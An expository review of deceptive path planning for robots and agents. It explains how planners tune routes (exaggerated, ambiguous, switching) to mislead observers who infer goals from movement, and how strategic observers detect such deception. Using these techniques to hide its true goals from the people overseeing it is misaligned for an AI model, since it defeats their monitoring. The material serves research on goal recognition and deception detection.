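# Why deception tuned to naive goal recognizers fails against strategic observers

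## How an observer infers a goal from movement

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing from what it has done so far. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly for practical uses such as security systems that predict which boarding gate a passenger is heading for, game characters that guess where a player is going, and homes that monitor residents with failing memory. In deceptive planning, the agent knows that someone is watching and chooses its route so that the observer guesses wrong. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), give the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one.

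To plan a deceptive route, an agent must predict what the observer will believe after each step. Most planning methods make this prediction with a goal-recognition model fixed in advance. The model is usually a short formula that converts the cost of a route into a probability, so the planned route only has to mislead an observer who reasons according to that formula.

### The setting

Masters and Sardina define the recognition problem by five parts: a map, a start, a set of candidate goals, a sequence of places where the observer has seen the agent, and a prior probability for each goal. The map consists of locations joined by links, and each link has a cost, which in the simplest case is distance. One of the candidates is the real goal, where the agent will stop. The observer knows the map, the start and the candidates, but not which candidate is real, and has to guess before the agent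 arrives.

The observer infers the goal using Bayes' rule. Before seeing any movement, the observer holds a prior belief P(G) in each goal G. After seeing part of a path, the observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood P(path | G), the probability that an agent bound for G would have moved this way. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior belief P(G | path). Bayes' rule does not specify how to calculate the likelihood, and this calculation is what distinguishes one observer from another.

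### From cost to belief

Early recognition systems compared what they observed with a library of hand-written plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with "planning in reverse". Given a map or a set of rules for action, ordinary planning software can work out what an agent would do to reach each possible goal. The observer then keeps the goals that have at least one optimal plan consistent with the observations. In their example, an agent walks through a building from room A to room B and later from F to G. Two of the three possible destinations can be reached by an optimal route that includes those moves, so the observer rules out the third.

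This test is brittle, because a single wasted step eliminates a goal for good. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, described a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who wanders a little on the way to one of six goals. No optimal plan for any goal fits the walk, so the older method would reject all six, including the one that the walker eventually reaches. Their remedy was to grade the goals. An agent pursuing a goal is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one, and the probability of a plan falls off exponentially as its cost rises. (Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution.)

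In its simplest version the resulting rule reads:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−Δ(G))

Δ(G) = C(path) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", as the weights have not yet been rescaled. S is the start and Q is the agent's current position. C(path) is the cost of the path taken from S to Q, while V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. The cost difference, Δ(G), is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the path taken so far, compared with the lowest-cost path from S. A goal with a cost difference of zero keeps its full weight, and each extra unit of cost divides the weight by about 2.7.

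*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses this plain exponential rule to predict what a person will infer from a robot's movement. The 2010 version differs in two ways. It compares the optimal plan that contains the observed moves with the optimal plan that does not, whereas the plain rule compares the first with the optimal plan overall. It also passes the difference, Δ, through an S-shaped curve, so that the likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency, and it is 1 in the plain rule.

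Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) that, on a map, changing the comparison affects the cost difference only where every optimal route to a goal contains the observed moves. This never happened in the test problems they generated at random from video-game maps and room layouts. Simplifying is more urgent in robotics, where planning a collision-free trajectory can take minutes while the observed robot keeps moving. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) builds on this line of work with a method that does not call a planner while the robot is moving.

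### A worked grid

This example applies the rule to a small grid with invented numbers. The agent starts at (0,0) and moves one step up, down, left or right at a time. Each step adds 1 to the path's length. The two candidate goals, L at (−3,6) and R at (3,6), are each nine steps from the start, and the observer initially gives each a probability of one half. The agent's real goal is R.

Suppose the agent takes three steps left, to (−3,0). L is now six steps away, straight up, so the whole journey to L would take nine steps. That is the length of the shortest journey, so the cost difference for L is 0. R is twelve steps away, so the whole journey to R would take fifteen steps, six more than the shortest, and the cost difference for R is 6. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for L and exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 for R. After rescaling, the observer's belief in R, the true destination, is still about 0.0025, or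 odds of roughly 400 to 1 against.

| Position | Steps taken | Cost difference for L | Cost difference for R | Belief in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1,0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| (−2,0) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| (−3,0) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.0025 |

Each step to the left adds two to the cost difference for R, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. A step upward brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount, so it doesn't change either cost difference. The observer's choice between the two goals therefore depends only on the agent's horizontal position x, and the belief in R is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

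The exact belief in R at (−3,0) depends on the assumptions. It is about 0.35 with β at 0.1, which describes an observer who expects much less efficiency. With β at 1, the S-shaped curve of 2010 gives roughly 0.005, because it assigns a goal with no cost difference a likelihood of one half instead of one. Unequal priors could also offset the evidence, but the observer would have to start out believing R is about 400 times as likely as L to be undecided after three steps left. With equal priors, L is more likely than R for every positive β.

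### Why a detour leaves no trace

One term in the cost difference does no work at all. C(path), the cost already paid, is the same number whichever goal the agent has in mind. In the formula it multiplies every goal's weight by the same factor, exp(−C(path)), and the rescaling removes that factor again. What remains is

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G)),

which contains the start, the current position and nothing in between.

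Suppose the agent on the grid first walks three steps right, to (3,0), and then six steps left, to (−3,0). After the first three steps, the observer gives R a probability of 0.9975. After all nine steps, the cost differences are 6 for L and 12 for R. Both are six higher than on the direct walk to (−3,0), so the gap between them is still six and the belief in R is again 0.0025. The detour has no effect on the final belief, though a human watcher would probably wonder why the agent first went right.

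Masters and Sardina proved the general result for rankings: on a map, the order in which the observer ranks the goals depends only on the agent's start and latest position. They call this kind of recognition "inherently Markovian", meaning that the past matters only through the present state. Their extended treatment, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), requires that the observer know the start, that each observation reveal the agent's full state (on a map, its location), and that the agent have made its moves in the order seen. Under these conditions, the beliefs for every location can be calculated before anyone enters the building and stored as a kind of heat map, which considerably reduces the computation needed during surveillance. Masters and Sardina concede that the method therefore cannot assign a gate a higher probability when an agent walks straight to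 it than when the agent first zigzags between several other gates.

With the S-shaped curve, the ranking also stays fixed, but wandering oddly makes the observer more confident in the favoured goal. On the grid, the nine-step detour lowers the belief in R from about 0.005 to 0.0025, which raises the belief in L. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found the same effect with an agent that walks toward one of three goals and then circles on the spot. The belief in the favoured goal was 0.969 on the agent's first visit and 0.984 on its second, whereas under the plain exponential it was 0.984 on every visit.

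They propose a repair in the same paper. Their modified observer measures how wasteful the agent's behaviour is whichever goal it has, and spreads the probabilities more evenly across the goals as the waste grows. A fall in confidence can then serve as a warning that the agent may be trying to deceive. This observer notices the nine-step detour, but it cannot detect a deceptive path that looks sensible for the wrong goal. The direct walk to (−3,0) is such a path. Its three steps are a perfectly efficient start to a journey to L, so they trigger no warning, although the agent is on its way to R.

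### Naive and strategic observers

A naive observer assumes that the agent moves efficiently to its goal and never considers that the agent may be deceptive. The observer in the formula is naive in this sense, and each assumption can be traced to a specific part of the formula.

The exponential encodes the assumption that agents move efficiently, because it penalises only extra cost. This assumption reasonably describes what people ordinarily expect. Before asking six novices to draw a deceptive path, Dragan and colleagues asked them to draw the path they would normally expect a robot to take to a goal, and all six drew a straight line. The assumption also works well on agents that are not trying to mislead the observer. Ramírez and Geffner tested their 2010 method in six domains, from stacking blocks to tracking students on a campus. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the true goal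 was among the top-ranked ones in at least 93 percent of problems once the observer had seen 30 percent of the actions. The hidden plans included both optimal and suboptimal ones, but none was designed to mislead.

In P(path | G), the agent's choice of path depends on its goal and on the costs of the map. The model assumes honesty by leaving out what the observer will conclude from the path, which is what a deceptive agent cares about. Recognition research has long distinguished three cases. In keyhole recognition the agent behaves as if nobody were watching, in intended recognition it tries to make its goal clear, and in deceptive or adversarial recognition it tries to mislead. Masters and Sardina observe that many cost-based methods implicitly assume the keyhole case, along with rational and honest behaviour.

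The naive observer also has no memory of earlier encounters. If the same agent walked left yesterday and ended up at R, today's calculation still starts from a prior of one half and arrives at 0.0025. Raising the prior for R would not really fix this, because the prior represents how often the agent goes to R, and the observer failed to learn how the agent moves when it goes there.

A strategic observer allows for deception and asks which real goal would have led the agent to choose this path. Like a naive observer, it uses Bayes' rule, and it can hold the same priors. Only the likelihood differs, because it must describe an agent that picks its path with the observer in mind.

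An observer can suspect deception without knowing how a deceptive agent would move. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents that learn their behaviour from rewards, distinguishes observers who do not believe they are being deceived from observers who are aware of the deception, and allows for cases in between. It adds that an aware observer must have some model of the deception, and that the agent does not know which one. An observer who merely distrusts every movement has no grounds for preferring L to R or R to L. To choose between them, the observer needs a view of how an agent bound for R would try to hide it, and of what an agent bound for L would do in the same position. After seeing the three steps to the left, a naive observer works out how much they would lengthen a trip to R, while a strategic observer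 asks how often an agent hiding that it is bound for R would begin this way.

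## How a path is tuned to mislead a naive observer

An observer uses an inference rule to turn a path into a belief about the goal. A deceptive planner does the reverse, searching the paths that end at the real goal for one that produces wrong beliefs along the way. Masters and Sardina reason that anyone who can rank goals by how likely they look can also rank them by how unlikely they look. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), robotics researchers often treat concealment in a similar way, as the inverse of legible motion, which lets a watcher recognise the goal early.

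Because the planner can calculate the naive observer's belief at every location in advance, it can add a penalty for being where the real goal looks likely, then search for a route with a low total in the usual way. On the grid from the previous section, the positions with high penalties are those right of the centre line.

Planners differ in which wrong beliefs they are designed to create. Many use a distinction from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two theorists of military deception. An agent can use simulation ("showing the false") to make the observer believe in a decoy goal, or dissimulation ("hiding the real") to leave the observer with no good reason to prefer any goal.

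### Exaggerated, switching and ambiguous paths

Dragan and colleagues first collected deceptive paths from people. In their Study 1, the six novices who had drawn straight lines as normal motion then drew misleading paths for a disc moving across a screen, in eleven layouts that varied in scale, distance and goal placement. When there were two goals, 67 percent of the drawings exaggerated the motion toward the decoy before turning to the real goal, and another 7 percent went efficiently to the decoy and then to the real goal. In 14 percent, the path alternated between suggesting one goal and the other, and about 5 percent stayed ambiguous for as long as possible.

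A senior animator, whom the researchers treated as an expert, also preferred exaggeration. His disc moved sideways until it was level with the decoy, then headed for the decoy and turned away only when it had almost arrived. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for most of its length, but considered it less deceptive because the exaggerated one would make the observer believe in the wrong goal for longer and with more confidence.

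Exaggeration shows the false. Switching and ambiguity both hide the real, switching by confusing the observer and ambiguity by removing the distinctive features of the motion. Dragan and colleagues gave each strategy a mathematical objective. If P(G, t) is the observer's belief in goal G at time t, then

exaggerated path: maximise ∫ P(decoy, t) dt

switching path: maximise ∫ P(σ(t), t) dt

ambiguous path: minimise ∫ |P(real, t) − P(decoy, t)| dt

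The integral adds up the belief over the whole journey. With only two candidate goals, making the decoy look as likely as possible is the same as making the real goal look as unlikely as possible. The function σ(t) specifies which goal the path should suggest at each moment. Dragan and colleagues divided the journey into quarters and alternated between the two goals, starting with the decoy and ending with the real goal.

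The software starts from the straight path and bends it a little at a time, keeping it smooth and clear of obstacles, until no small change improves the score. A very different path might still score better. The software also describes every path by a fixed number of points, equally spaced in time. Some such limit is necessary, because an agent free to stand next to L for a thousand steps could push the average belief in R almost to zero without getting any closer to R.

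### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina ask how close the agent can get to the real goal before the observer favours that goal. They call a position truthful if the real goal looks more likely there than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. With equal priors, every path begins at a deceptive position and ends at a truthful one. The last deceptive point lies somewhere between them, and after it the real goal remains the most likely.

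Masters and Sardina measure how late this point comes by how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed. At position Q, this is V(S, R) − V(Q, R), the shortest distance from the start to the real goal minus the shortest distance that remains. They use this measure instead of counting steps because an agent can circle a decoy for as long as it likes. Circling deceives the observer for longer but does not increase this value.

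The map sets a limit on how high the number can go. Consider a shortest route from R to L, and a position on it at distance r from R. The remaining distance to L is V(R, L) − r. The observer is undecided where the cost differences for the two goals are equal. The cost of the path so far appears in both and drops out, which leaves

r − V(S, R) = V(R, L) − r − V(S, L)

r = [V(R, L) + V(S, R) − V(S, L)] / 2

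Any position less than r from R is too far from L for the observer to prefer L or be undecided. With several decoys, the planner calculates r for each and takes the smallest value. Deception becomes impossible at a distance that Masters and Sardina call the radius of maximum probability. The formula gives a lower bound on this radius, because a map made of separate locations may have none at exactly the calculated distance.

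On the grid, L and R are six steps apart and each is nine steps from the start, so r = (6 + 9 − 9)/2 = 3. The corresponding position is (0,6), halfway between the goals. Once the agent is fewer than three steps from R, the observer will favour R whatever path the agent took.

With the formula, the planner can find a target, the deceptive position nearest to the real goal, without calculating any probabilities. Masters and Sardina tested four ways of using it. The simplest simulation takes an efficient path to the decoy and then continues to the real goal. The simplest dissimulation goes straight to the target and then to the real goal. A refinement of this dissimulation favours the decoy whenever there is a choice of routes to the target. The most thorough version removes every truthful position from the search before looking for the most efficient route to the target.

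They compared these strategies on 50 problems drawn from video-game maps, with three extra candidate goals added to each.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Share of paths deceptive at the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% early on, falling to 12% |
| By way of the decoy | 375.2 | 100% throughout |
| Straight to the target position | 245.2 | 62–92% |
| To the target, favouring the decoy | 245.6 | 66–90% |
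| To the target, avoiding truthful positions | 248.7 | 100% throughout |

The checkpoints lay between the start and the radius of maximum probability, beyond which every path is truthful. Going via the decoy made the journey 74 percent longer than the shortest path, while avoiding truthful positions deceived the observer just as reliably and made it only 15 percent longer. The planner took far longer to find these paths, but only because it calculated the observer's beliefs during the search, which it could do in advance on a familiar map. A good deceptive path therefore doesn't need long loops and detours against this observer.

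### Three deceptive paths on the grid

The exaggerated path on the grid resembles the animator's. The agent goes left 3, up 5, right 6 and up 1, taking 15 steps. The ambiguous path goes up 6 and right 3, taking 9 steps, the minimum needed to reach R. A switching path might go left 1, up 2, right 2, up 2, left 2, up 2 and right 4, also taking 15 steps. The last column of the table gives the observer's average belief in R over the positions reached after each step.

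| Path | Steps | Last deceptive step | Distance to R at that point | Average belief in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (right 3, up 6) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Exaggerated | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Ambiguous | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Switching | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.51 |

On the exaggerated path, the belief in R falls to 0.0025 at the third step and stays there through the eighth. It then rises as the agent crosses to the right, reaching one half at step 11 and 0.88 at step 12. On the ambiguous path, the belief is exactly one half for six steps and then jumps to 0.88.

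The exaggerated path is clearly better when measured by average belief, which corresponds to Dragan's objective. The ambiguous path is better when measured by the last deceptive point, since it stays deceptive until the limit of three steps from R and adds no steps. If the exaggerated path ran through L itself, it would also stay deceptive until three steps from R, and it would still take 15 steps. However, Masters and Sardina point out that when an agent reaches a decoy without stopping, a human watcher immediately knows that the decoy isn't the real goal. The exaggerated path therefore turns away one step short of L.

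The switching path also gets within three steps of R, but the observer favours R for three steps in the middle of the journey. Masters and Sardina call such a path weakly deceptive. A strongly deceptive path, such as the exaggerated or the ambiguous one, has no truthful position before its last deceptive point. The difference matters to the VIP's convoy because an enemy who guesses correctly halfway may act at once.

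Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, question whether ambiguity is deception at all. An observer who thinks the agent is going to either L or R is right, even without knowing which. Price and colleagues call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current position to the real goal, and deceptive if it could not. By this test, the ambiguous path contains no deceptive actions, and the exaggerated path contains only three, the initial steps to the left. The five steps up toward L count as truthful because going up from (−3,0) can also begin an optimal path to R, even though the naive observer is by then almost certain that the goal is L. The test has the advantage of not depending on any particular observer, but that also means it doesn't measure what an observer believes.

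### How well the paths deceived people

Dragan and colleagues tested their paths on people recruited online. In Study 2, they compared four paths: an exaggerated path generated by the software, the animator's path, a typical novice's path and a straight line to the real goal. Each of the 234 participants watched one video, which stopped at one of three moments, and then named the goal and rated their confidence.

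All three deceptive paths misled people significantly more than the straight line, except for the software's path at the last moment. By then it had begun to curve back, and 65 percent of those who saw it stop there named the correct goal. The novice's path, in which the disc hovered around the decoy before leaving, worked best late in the journey.

In Study 3, 313 participants saw an exaggerated, a switching or an ambiguous path, cut off at one of six moments. Exaggeration was the most deceptive, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all differences were statistically significant. Both exaggeration and ambiguity worked better than the formula predicted. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were unsure of the goal, as intended, but a surprisingly large number were confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one side while it was moving straight up the middle.

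The comments on the switching path suggest that some people used different rules from the formula's. Some went by the disc's last movement, while others chose the side where it had spent more time. The formula uses only the start and the latest position, so it ignores how long the disc spent on each side. It still correctly predicted that exaggeration would deceive people most.

Each participant in Studies 2 and 3 saw a single clip, with no warning that the disc might mislead them. The results therefore apply to an unprepared observer who meets the path for the first time. (Dragan and colleagues examined repeated deception separately, in their Study 7.)

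### Learned values and linear programs

The planners described so far work out the cost of a journey from a map. Liu and colleagues instead use agents that learn from rewards. For each goal G, the agent learns a Q-value, Q(s, a), the total reward that it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The evidence against a goal is then the sum, over all observed actions, of how far each fell short of the best one available:

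D(G) = Σ [Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ that the agent could have chosen in that situation. D(G) is zero if every action was optimal for G and negative otherwise. The belief in G is proportional to P(G) · exp(D(G)). If later rewards count as much as immediate ones and the result of each move is certain, most of the terms in the sum cancel, and D(G) is the negative of the cost difference. On the grid, the first step left is worse by two than the best step toward R, the same penalty as before.

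In the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues, the agent considers only actions that don't take it further from the real goal. From these it picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain, as measured by the Shannon entropy of the observer's beliefs. At the start of the grid, going up keeps both goals at one half, which is one bit of entropy. Going right raises R to 0.88 and lowers the entropy to about 0.53 bits, and going left is ruled out because it leads away from R. So the agent goes up until it is level with the goals and then turns right, which is the ambiguous path described above. With more goals, the model also drops decoys that have become implausible. Without this pruning, the agent zigzags, trying to keep every goal equally likely.

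A second model rewards the agent for actions that make little sense for any goal. Liu and colleagues tested both models against a naive recognizer on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pac-Man maps. They scored each path by how far, on average, the observer's belief in the leading decoy exceeded its belief in the real goal. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrational agents −0.13 and −0.009, depending on how much weight they gave to irrationality. The deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, but their scores were still negative, so on average the observer believed more strongly in the real goal than in the leading decoy. The irrational agents also took longer paths, some more than four times as long as the honest one.

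Liu and colleagues then showed the paths to 69 people and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. The results were broadly similar to those with the recognizer. After seeing a quarter of a path, participants did little better than chance. The deceptive agents generally reduced participants' accuracy. However, on maps with three goals, participants who had seen three-quarters of a path did slightly better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent. Liu and colleagues attributed this difference of less than 3 percent to noise.

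*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) extends deceptive planning to environments where actions have uncertain results, such as streets with unpredictable traffic. The observer expects the agent to prefer efficient routes but to choose among routes somewhat randomly, with a parameter α setting the expected amount of randomness. As before, the observer's belief about the goal depends only on the agent's starting and current positions.

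For an exaggerated path, they charge the agent at each position

1 + P(real) − P(most likely decoy).

This penalty is zero where the observer is certain of a decoy and two where the observer is certain of the real goal. With only two goals, it is twice the observer's belief in the real one. For an ambiguous path, the penalty is the sum, over all pairs of goals, of the difference between the observer's beliefs in the two.

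The planner then minimises the total expected charge by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear objective under linear constraints. It solves for the number of times the agent is expected to take each action in each place. The constraints require the agent to leave each place as often as it enters it, and to reach the real goal with the highest possible probability. Several solutions may be equally deceptive, so a second linear program picks the shortest. Unlike the gradual bending used by Dragan and colleagues, this method finds the best solution on the whole map.

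To compare the methods, Savas and colleagues showed sections of exaggerated paths to 320 people, one section each. The linear-programming paths led people to the wrong goal ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as paths produced by Dragan's method. Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, which goes by way of the decoy, also did significantly better than Dragan's method on this map. It failed in a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, where the route by way of the nearest decoy was also the shortest path to the real goal.

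In that second study, people's first guesses were wrong about equally often for the linear-programming path and for Dragan's. When participants also named a second most likely goal, both guesses were wrong more often for the linear-programming path.

Savas and colleagues also show that the chosen path depends strongly on the assumed observer. In one small environment, they varied α while keeping the map and goals fixed. When the observer expected near-perfect efficiency, the agent only had to leave the area covered by efficient routes to the real goal. As the observer came to expect more randomness, the agent had to move closer to the decoy. For α of 20 or more, the observer expected so much wandering that no movement could mislead it, and the planner returned the shortest path.

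### A fixed observer, known in advance

Before the agent takes its first step, all these planners calculate the beliefs that its path will produce. To do this, they need a rule linking paths to beliefs that stays the same whatever paths they choose. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows the costs the observer has in mind and the value of α, and they leave the effects of getting these wrong to future work. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive and might adapt after seeing the agent several times, but they consider the assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter.

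Liu and colleagues note that a path optimised against a model of the observer is optimal only if the real observer reasons in the same way, which they consider unlikely. They present their own two models as having no explicit observer, but the ambiguity model still equalises the beliefs that one particular formula assigns to the goals. An observer who interprets the same movements differently may not find the goals equally likely. Price and colleagues report that Kulkarni and colleagues, who approached the problem from a security perspective, similarly objected that it is risky to rely on one recognizer when nobody knows which one the observer will use.

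Planners published in 2025 and 2026 have relaxed other restrictions, but most still assume a fixed observer. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, let the observer interfere, for example by placing an obstacle where it should delay the agent most. The agent then tries to make the observer put the obstacle somewhere harmless. However, the planner predicts where the obstacle will go using the belief formula of Savas and colleagues unchanged.

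In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) plan only a few steps at a time, so the goals, the decoys and the strength of the deception can change along the way. Their agents choose moves at random, with higher probabilities for lower-cost moves. The method still assumes that the observer watches passively and expects an optimal path. Replacing the formula with a learned model doesn't necessarily remove this assumption. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes an earlier planner that assumes the observer is an already trained neural network.

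Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that most existing methods for deceptive path planning were designed for a single encounter with an observer who does not learn. Their paper, *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, is an exception. After each encounter, the observer learns the true goal and updates its recognition model on the complete path, while the agent learns what the observer predicted and adjusts its behaviour.

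## Why a tuned path reveals the goal once deception is expected

A deceptive planner chooses a path by reversing goal recognition. Because this procedure is fixed, an observer can reverse it too, by running the planner for every candidate goal and checking which of the resulting paths the agent is following.

### Running the planner in reverse

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The planner is deterministic. Given the map, the start, the candidate goals and the assumed observer, it returns one path for each real goal.
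2. Different real goals lead to different paths.
3. The observer knows the planner well enough to predict these paths.
4. The observer believes that the agent is using it.

If all four conditions hold, each predicted path belongs to exactly one goal. The observer knows the real goal as soon as the agent's movement matches only one predicted path, even if that path would mislead a naive observer.

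On the grid, the exaggerated path to R begins with three steps left, and the exaggerated path to L, its mirror image, begins with three steps right. An observer who knows this is certain of R after the first step left. The same step lowers the naive observer's belief in R to 0.12, and that belief doesn't return to one half until step 11. The informed observer learns more from this step than the naive observer learns from the first step of the plain path, which goes right and raises the belief in R to 0.88.

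Dragan and colleagues make the same point when they introduce their study of repeated deception. If a robot with two possible goals always signals the decoy, its actual goal must be the other one.

The argument still holds if some of its premises are weaker. An agent might choose at random among several exaggerated paths to R, some going left at once and others going up a little first. The observer can still infer the goal if all of these paths lean left and all the exaggerated paths to L lean right. Randomness helps only when it sometimes makes agents with different goals move alike. The ambiguous path does this without randomness, because its first six steps are the same for both goals. The observer also doesn't need to know the exact route. With two goals, it only needs to know that the agent starts out toward the wrong one.

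*A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes the equivalent situation for messages. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as a coordinate that a GPS spoofer misreports to a drone. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate the number by a certain amount and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Zhang and Zhu look for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium is "revealing" if each true number leads to a different report, because the receiver can then work out the true number even from a false report.

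In their numerical example, the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the true number by 1/8, and the penalty for lying is small. By their formula, a sender whose true number is 0.1 reports about 0.54, and the receiver correctly infers 0.1. The receiver would take a truthful report of 0.1 to mean about 0.004, so the sender can't stop lying without being underestimated. For true numbers above roughly 0.31, the sender runs out of larger numbers to report. The receiver remains uncertain only when several true numbers share one report.

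### A likelihood based on choice

In the strategic observer's version of Bayes' rule, the likelihood depends on the agent's choice of path instead of the path's efficiency:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · P(an agent with goal G chooses this path)

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a game between an attacker with two possible targets and a defender. After each move, the defender multiplies its belief in each target by the probability that an attacker bound for that target would make this move, given everything that has happened so far, and then rescales the result. Path costs do not appear in the rule and matter only through their influence on what the attacker chooses.

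A strategic observer can also use the agent's earlier steps as evidence of its goal. Unlike a naive observer, it can distinguish the nine-step detour to (−3,0) from the direct walk, because agents bound for L may turn around more or less often than agents bound for R.

This rule requires more knowledge than the naive one. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, consider a defender who always protects the most probable target. They point out that this defender would need to know the attacker's strategy from the beginning to judge how likely each action is for each target. To keep the calculation manageable, they restrict the defender to strategies that depend only on the attacker's current location. They argue that the location already carries much of the information about the attacker's intention, but they leave open whether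 the restriction makes the defender less effective.

The game of Rostobaya and colleagues also provides a measure of how much discovery harms the agent. After each move, the defender adds defences to one of the two targets and cannot relocate them later. The attacker wants as few as possible at its real target. Suppose the defender on the grid can add one unit per step and always adds it to the goal that looks more likely. Against the exaggerated path, a naive defender puts four or five units at R, depending on which goal it chooses when they tie at step 11. A defender who knows that the agent exaggerates puts all 15 there.

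The agent could have lost at most nine units on the plain path, because that path takes only nine steps. Exaggerating to an informed defender is therefore worse than not trying to deceive at all. It identifies the goal at once and gives the defender six extra steps to use that information.

Rostobaya and colleagues compared strategies on 20-by-20 grids with randomly placed obstacles, using 200 grids for each obstacle density. They generated exaggerated and ambiguous paths with Dragan's formula and tested them against a defender playing an equilibrium strategy. Both kinds of path did worse than the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and exaggeration did worse than ambiguity. Dragan and colleagues found the opposite order among unsuspecting viewers in Study 3.

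### When only some agents exaggerate

An observer will rarely know that every agent exaggerates. Suppose that a share q of agents do, and that the rest are honest and always go sideways first, toward their real goal, before going up. The observer sees three steps left. An exaggerating agent moves this way if its goal is R, and an honest agent does so if its goal is L. With equal priors,

belief in R = q / (q + (1 − q)) = q.

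If nine agents in ten exaggerate, a strategic observer's belief in R is 0.9, while the naive observer's is 0.0025. The strategic observer would reach the naive figure only by assuming that about one agent in 400 exaggerates.

Honest agents don't have to go sideways first, because any mixture of three steps left and six steps up is an equally short route to L. Let s be the probability that an honest agent bound for L starts with three steps left. Then

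belief in R = q / (q + (1 − q)s).

If honest agents toss a coin at each step to decide between left and up, s is 1/8. If they choose at random among all 84 shortest routes to L, s is 1/84, because only one of those routes begins with three steps to the left.

| Share of agents who exaggerate (q) | s = 1 | s = 1/8 | s = 1/84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
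| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The table gives the belief in R after three steps left. If honest agents always start this way, R becomes the better guess only when more than half of all agents exaggerate. If honest agents toss coins, it is enough for one in nine agents to exaggerate, and if they choose among all the shortest routes, one in 85 is enough.

Tuning a path to the naive formula makes the problem worse. That formula rewards the agent for going left immediately, but the more quickly an agent moves left, the less it resembles an honest agent on its way to L. When honest agents toss coins and q is 0.1, the strategic observer's belief in R is 0.18 after one step left, 0.31 after two and 0.47 after three. The naive observer becomes more confident of L with each of these steps.

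An agent could avoid this by tossing the same coins as an honest agent bound for L. The observer's belief in R would then equal q while the imitation lasted. On the exaggerated path, any imitation ends at step 9, when the agent is one step below L and turns right. No honest agent bound for L would do that, so the observer's belief in R jumps to 1 however small q is, while the naive observer's belief is still 0.018.

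Overshooting the decoy is even more revealing. If the agent takes a fourth step left, to (−4,0), the cost differences are 2 for L and 8 for R. The gap is still six, so the naive observer's belief in R stays at 0.0025. But the step is inefficient for both goals. If honest agents never waste steps, only a deceiver would be at (−4,0), and a strategic observer who knows that exaggerators bound for R sometimes overshoot will be certain that the goal is R.

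People do overshoot when they try to deceive. In Study 5, Dragan and colleagues recorded six people reaching for one of two objects on a table while trying to hide which one they wanted. In one reach, the hand swung beyond the straight line to the decoy, then passed close to the decoy on its way to the other object.

However, honest agents may also overshoot if they want to be understood. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* explains that motion meant to communicate a goal has to look unpredictable at first, so that the observer looks for an explanation, and then make sense once the observer thinks of the right goal. In its example, the most legible path curves away from the other goals. An observer who sees such a curve near L has to consider that the agent may be helpful and bound for L, or deceptive and bound for R. The overshoot proves deception only if no agent has a reason to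 signal its goal honestly.

### More than two goals

Ruling out the decoy identifies the real goal when there are only two goals, but leaves several candidates when there are more. Suppose there are n equally likely goals and every agent exaggerates toward a decoy picked at random from the other n − 1. If the observer sees an agent heading for a goal D, the agent's real goal can't be D, and an agent with any other goal would head for D with probability 1/(n − 1). The observer therefore has no reason to prefer any of the remaining goals and assigns each of them, including the real one, probability 1/(n − 1).

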